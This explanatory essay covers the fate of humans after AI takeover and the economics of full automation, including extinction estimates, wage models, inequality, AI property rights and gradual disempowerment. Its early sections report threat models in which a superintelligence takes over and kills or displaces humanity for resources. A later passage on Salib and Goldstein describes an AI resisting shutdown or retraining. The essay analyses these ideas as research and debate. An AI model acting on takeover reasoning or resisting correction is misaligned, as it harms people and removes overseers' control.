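Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight merely because it could. The share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is equivalent to $77.18 of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77.18 merely because he can afford it. He could spend the money on a very expensive cookie, but his wanting the cookie would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would. Even if he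 spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could pay for only about 2.2 billion things, and there are far more possible things than that.

This refutes the argument from size alone. An AI might still care slightly about humans, and then it would matter a great deal how little it had to give up to spare them.

An AI might also be content with a few gigawatts and leave the rest of the Sun's output alone. Yudkowsky doubts developers would settle for such an AI. If an AI left for the woods with a small solar panel, the company that built it would call it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build an energetic one to do its work. So even if most AIs wanted little energy, one that wanted far more could block out the Sun, unless the others stopped it.

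### The cost of waiting

Once an AI could capture the Sun's whole output, leaving Earth to humans would mean giving up the sunlight that reaches Earth. But the AI would start expanding from Earth, where the mines, factories and power stations are, and protecting people there could slow all of its later expansion.

The danger at this stage is heat. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the Sun. If machines started at today's human level and doubled their energy use every month, drawing on sources such as nuclear fusion, after about 13 months they would release heat as fast as Earth absorbs it from the Sun. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, warns in *The Problem* (2025) that self-copying machinery could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

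Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates how much an AI would lose by keeping people alive as it expands in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping them physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose some resources during the delay because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, but he puts the loss at well under a billionth of what AIs could eventually obtain. The AI could build at full speed until it was able to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. Leaving the Earth itself intact would take a longer delay, though probably still less than a year. Scanning people's brains and keeping them only as software might reduce the loss to as little as a trillionth of what AIs could obtain.

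An AI with only slight concern for people might therefore save them but destroy Earth. Greenblatt would count forced uploading as death for anyone who would still object to it after thinking it over.

A billionth can also be a lot in absolute terms. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* supposes that saving Earth would make the AI lose one galaxy out of a billion. Our own galaxy contains about 100 billion stars, and Earth uses 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. On those figures, the AI would lose about 2 × 10²⁰ times as much energy from the delay as from leaving Earth its sunlight. An AI might be willing to leave a gap in its Dyson sphere for that sunlight but unwilling to give up a galaxy.

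An impatient AI would lose much more by waiting. If it valued everything 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait, it would lose almost 1 per cent of what it wanted by waiting a month, which is millions of times more than a billionth. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would have less reason to take over.

Competition has a similar effect. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every month. If one pauses for a month to shelter people, the other becomes twice as large. The pause hardly reduces what the two can obtain together, but it cuts the share of the AI that paused from half to a third. In this respect a singleton might be safer for humans than several rival AIs, because it could wait a month without a rival overtaking it.

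### A trace of kindness

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI considered an AI that was completely indifferent to people. It could take the energy stored in living things as well as the Sun's, as long as plants and animals yielded more energy than it took to harvest them. Even if it wanted nothing people had, it would have a reason to get rid of them, because they might build another superintelligence. Soares thought killing everyone would be easier than watching them indefinitely. A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards per person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive, which makes this motive weak for an AI that is already secure.

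Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, objected that Soares had skipped the main question of whether the AI would be indifferent to human survival. He estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. With so little to gain, even a faint preference for or against human survival would determine whether the AI killed everyone. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on preserving the environment. Christiano thought that preferences form in messy ways, so an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that created it.

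He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. He considered pure indifference a less likely cause of death than wars between AIs, weak AIs that kill to win or keep power, or AIs with particular plans for the Earth, such as turning it into a giant data centre.

Soares answered that he had not thought much about such possibilities and had meant only to explain what an indifferent AI would do. He believed that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans. But it might satisfy that concern by creating an improved imitation of humanity, much as people preserving a wilderness might redesign it so that its animals no longer suffered.

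The two sides assume different things about what training does. In MIRI's account, training rewards outward behaviour and leaves the AI with goals that merely happened to coincide with reward. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar helped their ancestors survive, and people now invent junk food. A superintelligence could likewise find ways to satisfy its goals that no longer involved people. Christiano and Greenblatt expect the AI to have a mixture of many values, some of which would probably concern humans, because human writing and human wishes play such a large part in training.

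Humans are some evidence for the second view, because many people are slightly kind to other species even though natural selection was not directed at producing that kindness. But one species is a very small sample, and nobody knows which features of human evolution produced the kindness. A commenter on Greenblatt's post added that, if slight kindness appeared by default, alignment should be fairly easy, because developers would only have to amplify it. This argument may underestimate how hard it is to amplify one motive without distorting it, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who expects both that kindness will appear by default and that alignment will fail.

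An AI that cares slightly about humans might still not act on that concern. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that valued humanity a hundredth as much as a galaxy would always choose the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of concern, in which the AI is willing to give up about a billionth of whatever it has. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly strict utilitarians would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics think a superintelligence is much more likely to compare the options directly.

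If small motives can affect whether an AI spares humans, so can small motives to harm them. An AI with a slight wish to make Earth more beautiful or more law-abiding might find this easier without people. Greenblatt thinks active motives of this kind are unlikely to lead an AI to kill most people, partly because an AI that reflected on its values would probably not care so specifically about the humans who happen to be alive.

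Others might also offer the AI something in return for keeping people alive. The AI might expect to meet aliens who value other civilisations, or it might make bargains with distant beings it cannot contact, with each side acting on a prediction of what the other will do. Greenblatt hopes that AIs would care slightly about people, and he attributes about 60 per cent of that hope to such trades and about 40 per cent to the AI's own concern. His case for survival is therefore more speculative than it first appears. The trading partners might also prefer frozen copies of people, or people kept in a zoo.

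### Estimates

Greenblatt's post gives rough probabilities for these arguments. He gives an 85 per cent chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 per cent chance that the AIs would have such a motive and it would be enough. He raises this to about 75 per cent because some AIs might care more than slightly or might not want to expand quickly.

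He estimates a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion causes human extinction, a 4 per cent chance that AIs cause it because they actively want to kill or transform people, and about a 5 per cent chance that the takeover itself causes it, for a total of roughly 25 per cent. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die anyway, so the expected death toll is about half of everyone alive. An AI that already had secure control would no longer need to kill to win power, so on these figures the remaining risk of extinction would be nearer 20 per cent.

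In the comments, he later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25 to 35 per cent, and of the chance of extinction or something close to it from 15 to about 25 per cent. Another reader accepted the structure of his argument but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at only 10 to 15 per cent. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not act aggressively and soon. That figure allows for the possibility that no AI takes over, so their estimate of the chance of extinction once an AI is in control must be at least as high.

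None of these estimates comes from data about superintelligent machines, and Greenblatt describes his own as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The estimates vary widely mostly because of the disagreement about training and values. Even the more hopeful ones imply a risk of death far higher than people accept from any other technology.

### Trading with something stronger

If the AI did not care about people, they might still hope to be useful to it. Comparative advantage, a principle associated with the economist David Ricardo, implies that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this by measuring costs in energy. In a similar example, suppose a human and an AI can each make chairs and songs at these costs:

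| | Energy per chair | Energy per song |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 units | 10 units |
| AI | 1 unit | 2 units |

The AI needs less energy than the human to write a song or make a chair. But the AI could make two chairs with the energy it uses to write a song, while the human could make only one with the energy they use. The human therefore gives up fewer chairs by writing a song. If they trade one song for one and a half chairs, both are better off than if they had worked alone. The human gets the chairs for 10 units of energy instead of 15, and the AI gets the song for 1.5 units instead of 2.

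The human may still be unable to live on this. The AI will never pay more than 2 units of energy for a song, because it can write one for that. If the human has to buy the 10 units that go into each song, for example as food, they lose at least 8 units per song. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, by charlesd353, points out that comparative advantage shows who should do which task, not what anyone gets paid. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) similarly argues that people could always find some work, but it might not pay for enough food.

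The principle also doesn't stop the AI from taking the human's energy. By trading, the AI saves half a unit on each song. If it seized the human's 10 units, it could write five songs. Trade is the better choice only if seizing the energy would use more than 9.5 units of the AI's own, and an AI that already controls the world could probably do it with much less. Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to the whole planet. It would be surprising if humans could use Earth's sunlight to make things that a superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light.

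Ricardo's model avoids the problem by assuming that each party can refuse to trade and live on its own. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a response to Yudkowsky, changes Ricardo's example of trade between England and Portugal so that a dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator would still want an efficient division of labour between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted for them. If people turned out to be unusually productive, an AI in the dictator's position might keep them alive and force them to work.

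Horses could not refuse. Once cars and tractors could do their work, owners had little reason to feed so many of them. charlesd353 cites figures showing that the number of horses has fallen since 1890 by about 40 per cent worldwide and 90 per cent in Europe.

### Pets and wildlife

Many of the horses left in rich countries are there because people like them, and some probably live better than a cart horse did. Their owners still decide where they live, whether they breed and when they die, as pet owners do. A pet dog may have plenty of food, good medical care and affection, but breeders have given some dogs flat faces that make breathing hard, because buyers like the look. An AI that was fond of people might keep them healthy and amused while gradually changing them to suit its taste.

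Wild animals live more in their own way, but they get no help when they are ill and lose their habitat when someone wants the land. People in a human reserve could have their own laws, religions and elections, but no influence over where its borders ran. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suspects that a very advanced mind would see people as more like trees than dogs. It might look after them according to its own idea of what was good for them and give little weight to what they said they wanted.

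Unlike animals, people can explain what they want, including that they want to be left alone, and an AI that respected those wishes even slightly could protect them from the worst of what happens to pets. But people would also understand their position, and comfort might not make up for knowing that they could never change it.

An AI could also end humanity without killing anyone. The number of horses fell partly because owners bred fewer of them. If an AI gave everyone a long and pleasant life but allowed no more children, humanity would die out in little more than a century. In an early estimate of how many people AIs would kill, Greenblatt explicitly left out cases in which people lived a normal lifespan and civilisation then ended.

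*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the permanent loss of human influence as a separate catastrophe from extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups both outcomes under an "extinction doctrine" because both could follow from losing control of superintelligence. How much the difference matters depends on what people hope for. Soares wrote that he had hardly considered whether humans would end up dead or in an alien zoo, because he cared far more about what happened to the rest of the universe. A commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed.

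## What humans would earn if machines could do all the work

If humans survive and the law still protects their wages and property, how well they live will depend largely on what they earn. Most people now live mainly on wages. Standard economic models imply that once machines could do every job, most of the world's income would go to the machines' owners. Wages could rise or fall, depending on a model's assumptions. Economists also disagree about how much people would still pay for work because a human did it.

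### Labour share and wages

Economists call the inputs that produce goods and services factors of production. Labour is human work, and capital is everything else productive, such as a barber's scissors or a data centre. Economists often count land and other natural resources separately, because nobody can make much more of them. Energy and computing power come mostly from capital, such as power stations and chips, but they deserve separate attention here because they limit how much work machines can do.

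The labour share is the fraction of total income that workers receive as wages. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so wages can rise even when the share falls. If the share fell from 60 to 6 per cent while output per worker grew 20-fold, the average wage would double. Workers could then buy twice as many ordinary goods, but the owners of capital would outbid them for anything in fixed supply, such as houses by the sea.

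The economists Trammell and Korinek surveyed the research and found that models consistently predict workers would receive a much smaller share of income if machines took over all production. Wages may rise or fall, depending on whether doubling every input doubles output, how important natural resources are, and which inputs new technology makes more productive.

### Wages as the price of computing power

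*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes the clearest case that labour's share of income can collapse without wages collapsing. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that people eventually learn how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power (which includes the energy robots need for physical work), and that total computing power keeps growing without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price will rise without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, doing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. It might include crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics.

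Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If people alone did one such job while machines did everything else, the machines' output would keep growing and the people's would not. That job would eventually limit the output of the whole economy, and moving some computing power to it would raise total output. So even with comparative advantage, humans would have no bottleneck job to themselves, although they can go on working alongside the machines. Employers may leave some supplementary work entirely to people, because the computing power is more useful elsewhere.

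Once machines can expand every bottleneck, human and machine contributions to output add up. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is *Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*). Here *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. A worker earns *A* times the computing power needed to replace them in whichever of their tasks is hardest to automate. People in supplementary jobs that nobody has automated earn less than this, because employers would use machines if they had to pay more.

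Suppose 100 workers each do work that would otherwise take one unit of computing power, and each unit produces $50,000 a year. The economy starts with 100 units of computing power, then grows to 1,000 and later to 10,000.

| Computing power | Machine output | Human output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $5 million | $5 million | 50% | $50,000 |
| 1,000 units | $50 million | $5 million | 9% | $50,000 |
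| 10,000 units | $500 million | $5 million | 1% | $50,000 |

The workers produce and earn the same amount throughout, and their share collapses only because the rest of the economy grows. In the last row, output would fall by just 1 per cent if they all stopped working, which is why Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed".

He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, that all existing computers together perform about 10²¹, and that computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. At that level, eight billion brains would account for less than one part in 10²⁶ of all computation. But by the same estimates, human brains together now have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. If replacing a worker took as much computation as a brain performs, the labour share could stay high for years after AI had learned to do every job. The share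 would collapse much sooner if AI needed less computation than a brain, as it already does for arithmetic.

The effect of better software on wages depends on which jobs it improves. If programmers halved the computing power needed for every job, each unit of computing power would produce twice as much and wages would stay the same. If they halved it only for translation, translators' pay would fall by about half, unless they could move to other work.

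Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Suppose some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they produce today. If that raised total output, they would already have moved in an efficient economy. So they must add at least as much where they are, and in a competitive market their wages reflect what they add. The argument applies to total wages, not to each person's, so some people could lose a great deal.

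How suddenly they lose it depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and only the software is missing, a job can disappear as soon as the software works. One sign of scarce computing power is the rental price of the H100, a widely used AI chip. In a debate on AI and economics that he hosted in June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that the price was higher than three years earlier, although much better chips had since appeared.

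The zone also needs land and energy. If AI companies outbid the people in the zone for these, those people could no longer afford to live as they do now. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee then fails, but he expects AI to increase the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that combined income from wages and land rents would still rise, though people who own no land could be worse off.

*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* similarly finds that if machines and workers are perfect substitutes, more machines will not push wages to zero. Wages equal what a worker can produce without help, so they stagnate if that output stops rising. But we cannot determine how high those wages would be from economic theory alone.

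### Falling wages and rich owners

Wages do fall in an earlier model by Hanson, from his 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He treats the economy as a large set of jobs, each of which becomes more valuable when the others are done well. While computers are expensive, they take only the jobs they are best at, which makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, and wages rise with the economy. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs, until nearly everyone competes with them directly and wages fall.

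Once machines can do all the work, no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs to do the same job, and that cost falls with the price of computers. Hanson assumes this price halves every two years. In his example, growth in world output jumps from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year, but the number of machine workers grows even faster, so each worker, human or machine, adds less and less to output.

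A person who earns $50,000 from work and $1,000 from savings when this phase begins would earn only about $1,600 from work ten years later, because the price of computers would have halved five times. Output would have doubled every 18 months, so the savings would bring in roughly $100,000 if the person had kept the same fraction of the world's capital. Someone without savings would have only the $1,600, which may not be enough to live on.

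In Hanson's model, wages can rise for a long time before they fall, so today's wages are weak evidence about which model is right. The fall could also come quickly. In one of his examples, machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to three-quarters in four years.

Hanson and Restrepo reach different results mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens when every input grows together. Restrepo assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output. In Hanson's example, doubling them raises output by only about 70 per cent, as one might expect if some other input, such as land, were fixed. Epoch AI also assumes diminishing returns of this kind when it argues that wages could fall below subsistence. It uses the formula *Y* = *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ, where *Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *A* is the level of technology. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, and AI multiplies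 both the number of workers and the amount of capital by 100. Output grows only 63-fold, so the wage falls by 37 per cent. If *b* were 0.4, output would also grow 100-fold and the wage would not change.

Better technology would raise wages in either case. Whether wages fall therefore depends on whether AI can find substitutes for scarce land, energy and materials faster than it uses them up, which nobody knows yet. Hanson's result also requires computers to keep getting cheaper, and physical limits will presumably stop that at some point.

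### Inequality once capital replaces labour

Under both models, people's incomes would eventually depend mostly on what they owned. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel ask how unequal such a world would become. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow unless wars or redistribution interrupt it.

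Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated more capital, such as hammers, each hammer earned its owner less because a worker can use only so many, while workers became more valuable because they had more hammers to use. This limited inequality. But if robots can use the hammers and build more robots, owners can keep accumulating capital without its value falling much, and wages no longer catch up.

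Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to rise because poorer people own little of what would gain most in value. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and houses make up about half the wealth of the poorest half. Ordinary houses don't help build robots or train AI. Company shares would gain much more, but 42 per cent of Americans owned none in 2022, and the Gini coefficient for publicly traded shares is above 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest, as an illustration, that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at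 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

It would settle there only if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. If two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20 per cent a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half its income, the first will be nearly 80 times as rich after 50 years. The rich may also have access to better investments. Private companies, which ordinary savers usually cannot invest in, held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19 per cent.

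Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up. They have grown quickly by bringing modern machines to workers who had few, but this works only while workers are scarce elsewhere. Countries with valuable minerals might do better, though only about 5 per cent of world income comes from natural resources.

The argument holds only if machines replace labour fully, differences in saving last for generations, and governments redistribute little. If people remained necessary for something important, their share of income could even rise. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that it is easy to lose track of the separate parts, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Wear matters because it reduces what owners can keep. If a robot earns $10,000 a year and its owner spends $8,000 a year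 replacing it, the owner has only $2,000 to spend, a fifth of the total income from capital.

An economy of robot factories could keep growing even with few customers who live on wages. In the debate that Patel hosted, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, explained that a lack of customers would shrink the economy only if the rich wanted nothing more and also stopped investing. He thinks both are very unlikely to happen together.

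### Whether people would still pay for people

Labour could keep a larger share if customers cared who did the work. In Hanson's model, wages would again rise with total output if people always spent a fixed fraction of income on services that only humans could provide.

Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) shows that even a mild preference for human work could lead people to spend most of their budget on it once machine-made goods are abundant. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − *e*⁻ᴷ) + (1 − *e*⁻ᴸ), where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can contribute at most 10 points and human services at most 1. If human services are held at one unit, the person spends 9 per cent of their budget on them when there is one unit of machine-made goods, 52 per cent when there are five and 99 per cent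 when there are ten.

In Restrepo's model, a tenfold increase in computing power cuts the labour share from 50 to 9 per cent, whereas in this example a tenfold increase in machine-made goods raises it from 9 to 99 per cent. It rises because people soon have almost all the machine-made goods they could want, so the price of those goods falls faster than their quantity increases.

Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to approach zero, mainly because machines will also invent new things for people to want. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and tents, and then spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and the share they spend on singers is still close to zero. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of US soda sales in 1940 to less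 than a fifth today, because other companies kept inventing alternatives.

Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who can choose between an ordinary concert and an astonishing machine-made experience may skip the concert even if it is free. If this happened widely, both wages and labour's share of income could fall. Beaches, historical artefacts, patented products and other scarce things would also compete for people's money. Armies, lawyers and advertisers may buy ever more machine labour just to outdo their rivals.

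Imas is more hopeful. In *What will be scarce?*, he predicts growth in what he calls the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of what the customer pays for. It includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hospitality workers as well as artists. He points out that about 40 per cent of American workers were farmers in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent are now. Food became cheap, and people spent the money they saved on other things. He cites research attributing more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. Rich households already spend proportionally more on restaurants, education and entertainment.

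He also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Making a print one of a kind raised its value by 44 per cent if a human had made it, but by only 21 per cent if AI had been involved. This suggests buyers value a link to a particular person, though a preference for original art may not extend to childcare or medicine. Starbucks has hired more baristas after deciding it had been a mistake to automate its cafes, but its customers were comparing baristas with today's machines.

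Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, and argues only that it will stay substantial. Trammell replied in the comments that what the rich buy today is a poor guide to what everyone will buy later. The rich of the Dark Ages also spent more on human performers, yet performers still receive almost none of total spending, even though people are now hundreds of times richer. This is a strong objection to predictions about the distant future, but a weaker one for the next few decades, because the sectors on Imas's list already employ nearly 50 million Americans, and many customers may want a human nurse or teacher for as long as they live.

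What humans earn would also depend on who has the money. In the debate with Patel, Trammell argued that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most and eventually own nearly everything. The labour share will then depend on what they buy, and will be lower if they want rockets and data centres rather than therapists. Imas answered that if capital became abundant enough for its returns to fall, such people would have less reason to save and would spend more. Patel added that machines that bought things for themselves would have no reason to prefer a human barista.

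Even a small labour share could support good wages if output grew enough, though a few star performers might collect most of the money. Imas says nobody can settle the question yet because, for most jobs, researchers have not measured how much more people would pay to have a human do the work.

### Pay and jobs in 2026

The share of US income that goes to workers has already fallen to a record low of 52.8 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It peaked at 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). On a different measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income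 falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

AI cannot have caused most of this fall. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr, who dates the start of the decline to 2001, long before modern AI. Some of the fall may only reflect changes in accounting rules. Imas mentioned research finding that the share has not fallen at all if those rules are held constant.

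The job figures are also hard to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4 per cent because people left the labour force (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year and prices by 3.7 per cent, so real pay fell slightly. Spending on AI helped to create jobs in manufacturing. In June, Imas said that any effect of AI on employment was hard to see, apart from slightly weaker hiring of junior programmers.

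These figures describe an economy in which people still do most jobs. In Restrepo's and Hanson's models, wages can rise at this stage, so a good or bad year for workers would not show what they will earn once machines can do everything.

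## Whether owning capital would keep humans secure

If wages dwindle, people might live on what they own, as landlords and many pensioners do now. In the most hopeful version, machines do the work and humans, as investors, collect the profits. This would keep people secure only if they owned the capital when machines took over the work, and if their share did not shrink too far afterwards. The law would also have to keep protecting their property, and ownership would have to give them some control over what the machines did.

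Humans already own everything in law, directly or through companies, charities and states, because no AI can hold property. But dividends go only to the particular people who own capital, and people without any gain nothing when it replaces labour. In the baseline of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), AI owners' profits settle near an eighth of total output. They rise to about a quarter if AI companies can charge more as automation deepens, and approach half if AI businesses also take over a growing share of the economy.

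In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He also thinks AI might bring superabundance and unprecedented freedom. The outcome may depend largely on who owns the machines at the start and whether those owners can keep them.

### How old wealth loses ground

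Before the Industrial Revolution, small landowning classes held most of the capital in farming societies and usually ran their politics. They seemed well placed to profit from industry, since factories, canals and railways needed investment. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force in most industrial countries, often without violence.

One reason was that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Land gave a steady, familiar return, while factories were riskier but could earn far more. A successful industrialist could use the profits from one factory to build the next without asking a landowner for money. Landowners could not easily protect themselves by investing a little in everything, because much of the growth came from firms that did not exist yet or did not sell shares to outsiders. Investors have the same difficulty with start-ups today.

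Landowners also did not know what their land was worth to other people. Suppose every farmer can earn £100 a year from a plot, and the landlord charges £90. An industrialist who can earn £1,000 from a factory on the same plot will pay £90 if that is the going rate. The landlord's share of what the land yields then falls from 90 per cent to 9 per cent. Humans who rented out land or power stations to AI companies might also charge too little, because the companies would know much better what they could do with the property.

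The comparison with the aristocracy has limits. Some landowners grew very rich because they happened to own coal or the fields around a growing city. The aristocracy also lost its share of wealth to other people, who could own factories. As long as AIs cannot own anything, every new fortune belongs to some human, so the old rich can lose their share only to other people. Humanity as a whole could lose its share if AIs were allowed to own property, or if companies that no human really controlled kept reinvesting their profits.

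In that case, even a small difference in growth would matter. If human wealth grew by 25 per cent a year and AI wealth by 30 per cent, the ratio of human to AI wealth would roughly halve in 18 years ((1.25/1.30)¹⁸ ≈ 0.49). This could happen without cheating if both groups earned 30 per cent but humans spent a sixth of their income while AIs reinvested all of theirs. If humans started with 90 per cent of all wealth, they would have 82 per cent after 18 years, 50 per cent after 56 years and 15 per cent after a century.

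The same humans would be about 55 times as rich after 18 years as at the start. Their falling share would matter mainly when they bought things in fixed supply. If the price of land rose in step with total wealth, human wealth would buy only a sixth as much land after a century as at the start. Growth this fast could not continue for a century on one planet, but a smaller gap in growth rates would have the same effect more slowly.

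### Law or shared values

A property title protects its holder only if others respect it. Machines far more capable than people might respect it because they shared human values, or because they had to live under the same law.

One argument for relying on law compares people living among superhuman machines to immigrants who have retired abroad, with savings but few skills to sell. A sensible person choosing a country to retire to would ask whether it protected savings and kept crime down, and would hardly check how its citizens answered surveys about their values. If the machines used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, they would have their own reason to uphold it. People could then tolerate machines with very strange aims, as long as the machines pursued them through trade rather than theft.

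However, AIs might take everything legally. If they were indifferent to humans, they could vote to tax land and materials so heavily that people could no longer afford to live. Young people today could vote to seize the savings of the old. They don't, partly because they expect to grow old, care about their parents and would find it hard to organise. AIs would not grow old or have human parents, and they might find organising easy.

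Defenders of the argument reply that any AI that helped to rob humans might be robbed next, so everyone has a reason to defend everyone's property as long as nobody knows who will be strong in the future. This reply is weaker when insiders and outsiders are easy to tell apart. In the nineteenth century, American courts enforced property rights among settlers while the government took land from Native Americans, and the settlers' own titles remained secure.

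Respect for the law is also a value, so developers who can build machines that reliably obey the law can probably give them other values too. If developers cannot make machines reliably obey the law, it will not stop a machine strong enough to ignore it. Law is therefore most useful while several powers are matched closely enough to need a way of settling disputes.

### Property rights for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people would be safer if AIs owned property. The argument concerns AIs that can plan strategically, have at least moderate power and want things that people do not want.

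Under present law, such an AI belongs to the company that made it. If it shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI therefore has a reason to resist being shut down or retrained, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein conclude that humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, like two powers in an arms race.

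They think two obvious remedies would fail. Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. Promising not to shut it down is not credible, because people could break the promise later as AIs became more capable. The promise also could not help one side without hurting the other.

They propose instead letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. A contract that only banned a takeover would be useless, because if the AIs broke it, nobody would be left to sue them. But people and AIs could make billions of small bargains, such as trading computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain would leave both sides a little better off, and a war would end all future ones.

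The earlier payoffs for an arms race show how trade could change the choice. Each side got 3 points if both held back and 2 if neither did. If only one held back, it got 1 and the other got 4. If trade adds 2 points for each side when both are peaceful, each gets 5, which is more than the 4 it would get by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. Peace is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to keep it. If trade added 10 points instead of 2, that threshold would fall to 10 per cent.

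So trade reduces the trust that peace requires, but some is still needed. Trade also gives no protection once an AI can take what it wants more easily than it can buy it, as in the example of chairs and songs. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still occur in many ways. They expect people to have something worth trading for longer than many think, but they do not promise that this will last.

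Property would also give AIs something to lose, so courts could deter them with fines. But AIs that can own property could save and reinvest until they owned almost everything. Supporters of AI property rights compare humans in that world to South Koreans, who are rich even though the American economy is far larger than theirs. The comparison is reassuring only if the AIs do not want the humans' land and energy. A compromise would be to let the first such AIs own a limited amount of property, without extending the right to every copy they made of themselves.

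### Institutions that no longer need people

Human owners could lose their security even if AIs owned nothing and broke no laws. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because these systems cannot function without people. People steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. People also influence them simply by being needed, since companies depend on workers and governments depend on taxpayers and soldiers. As in Critch's stories, this influence can disappear without anyone plotting to remove it, because companies and governments that refuse to replace people with machines fall behind.

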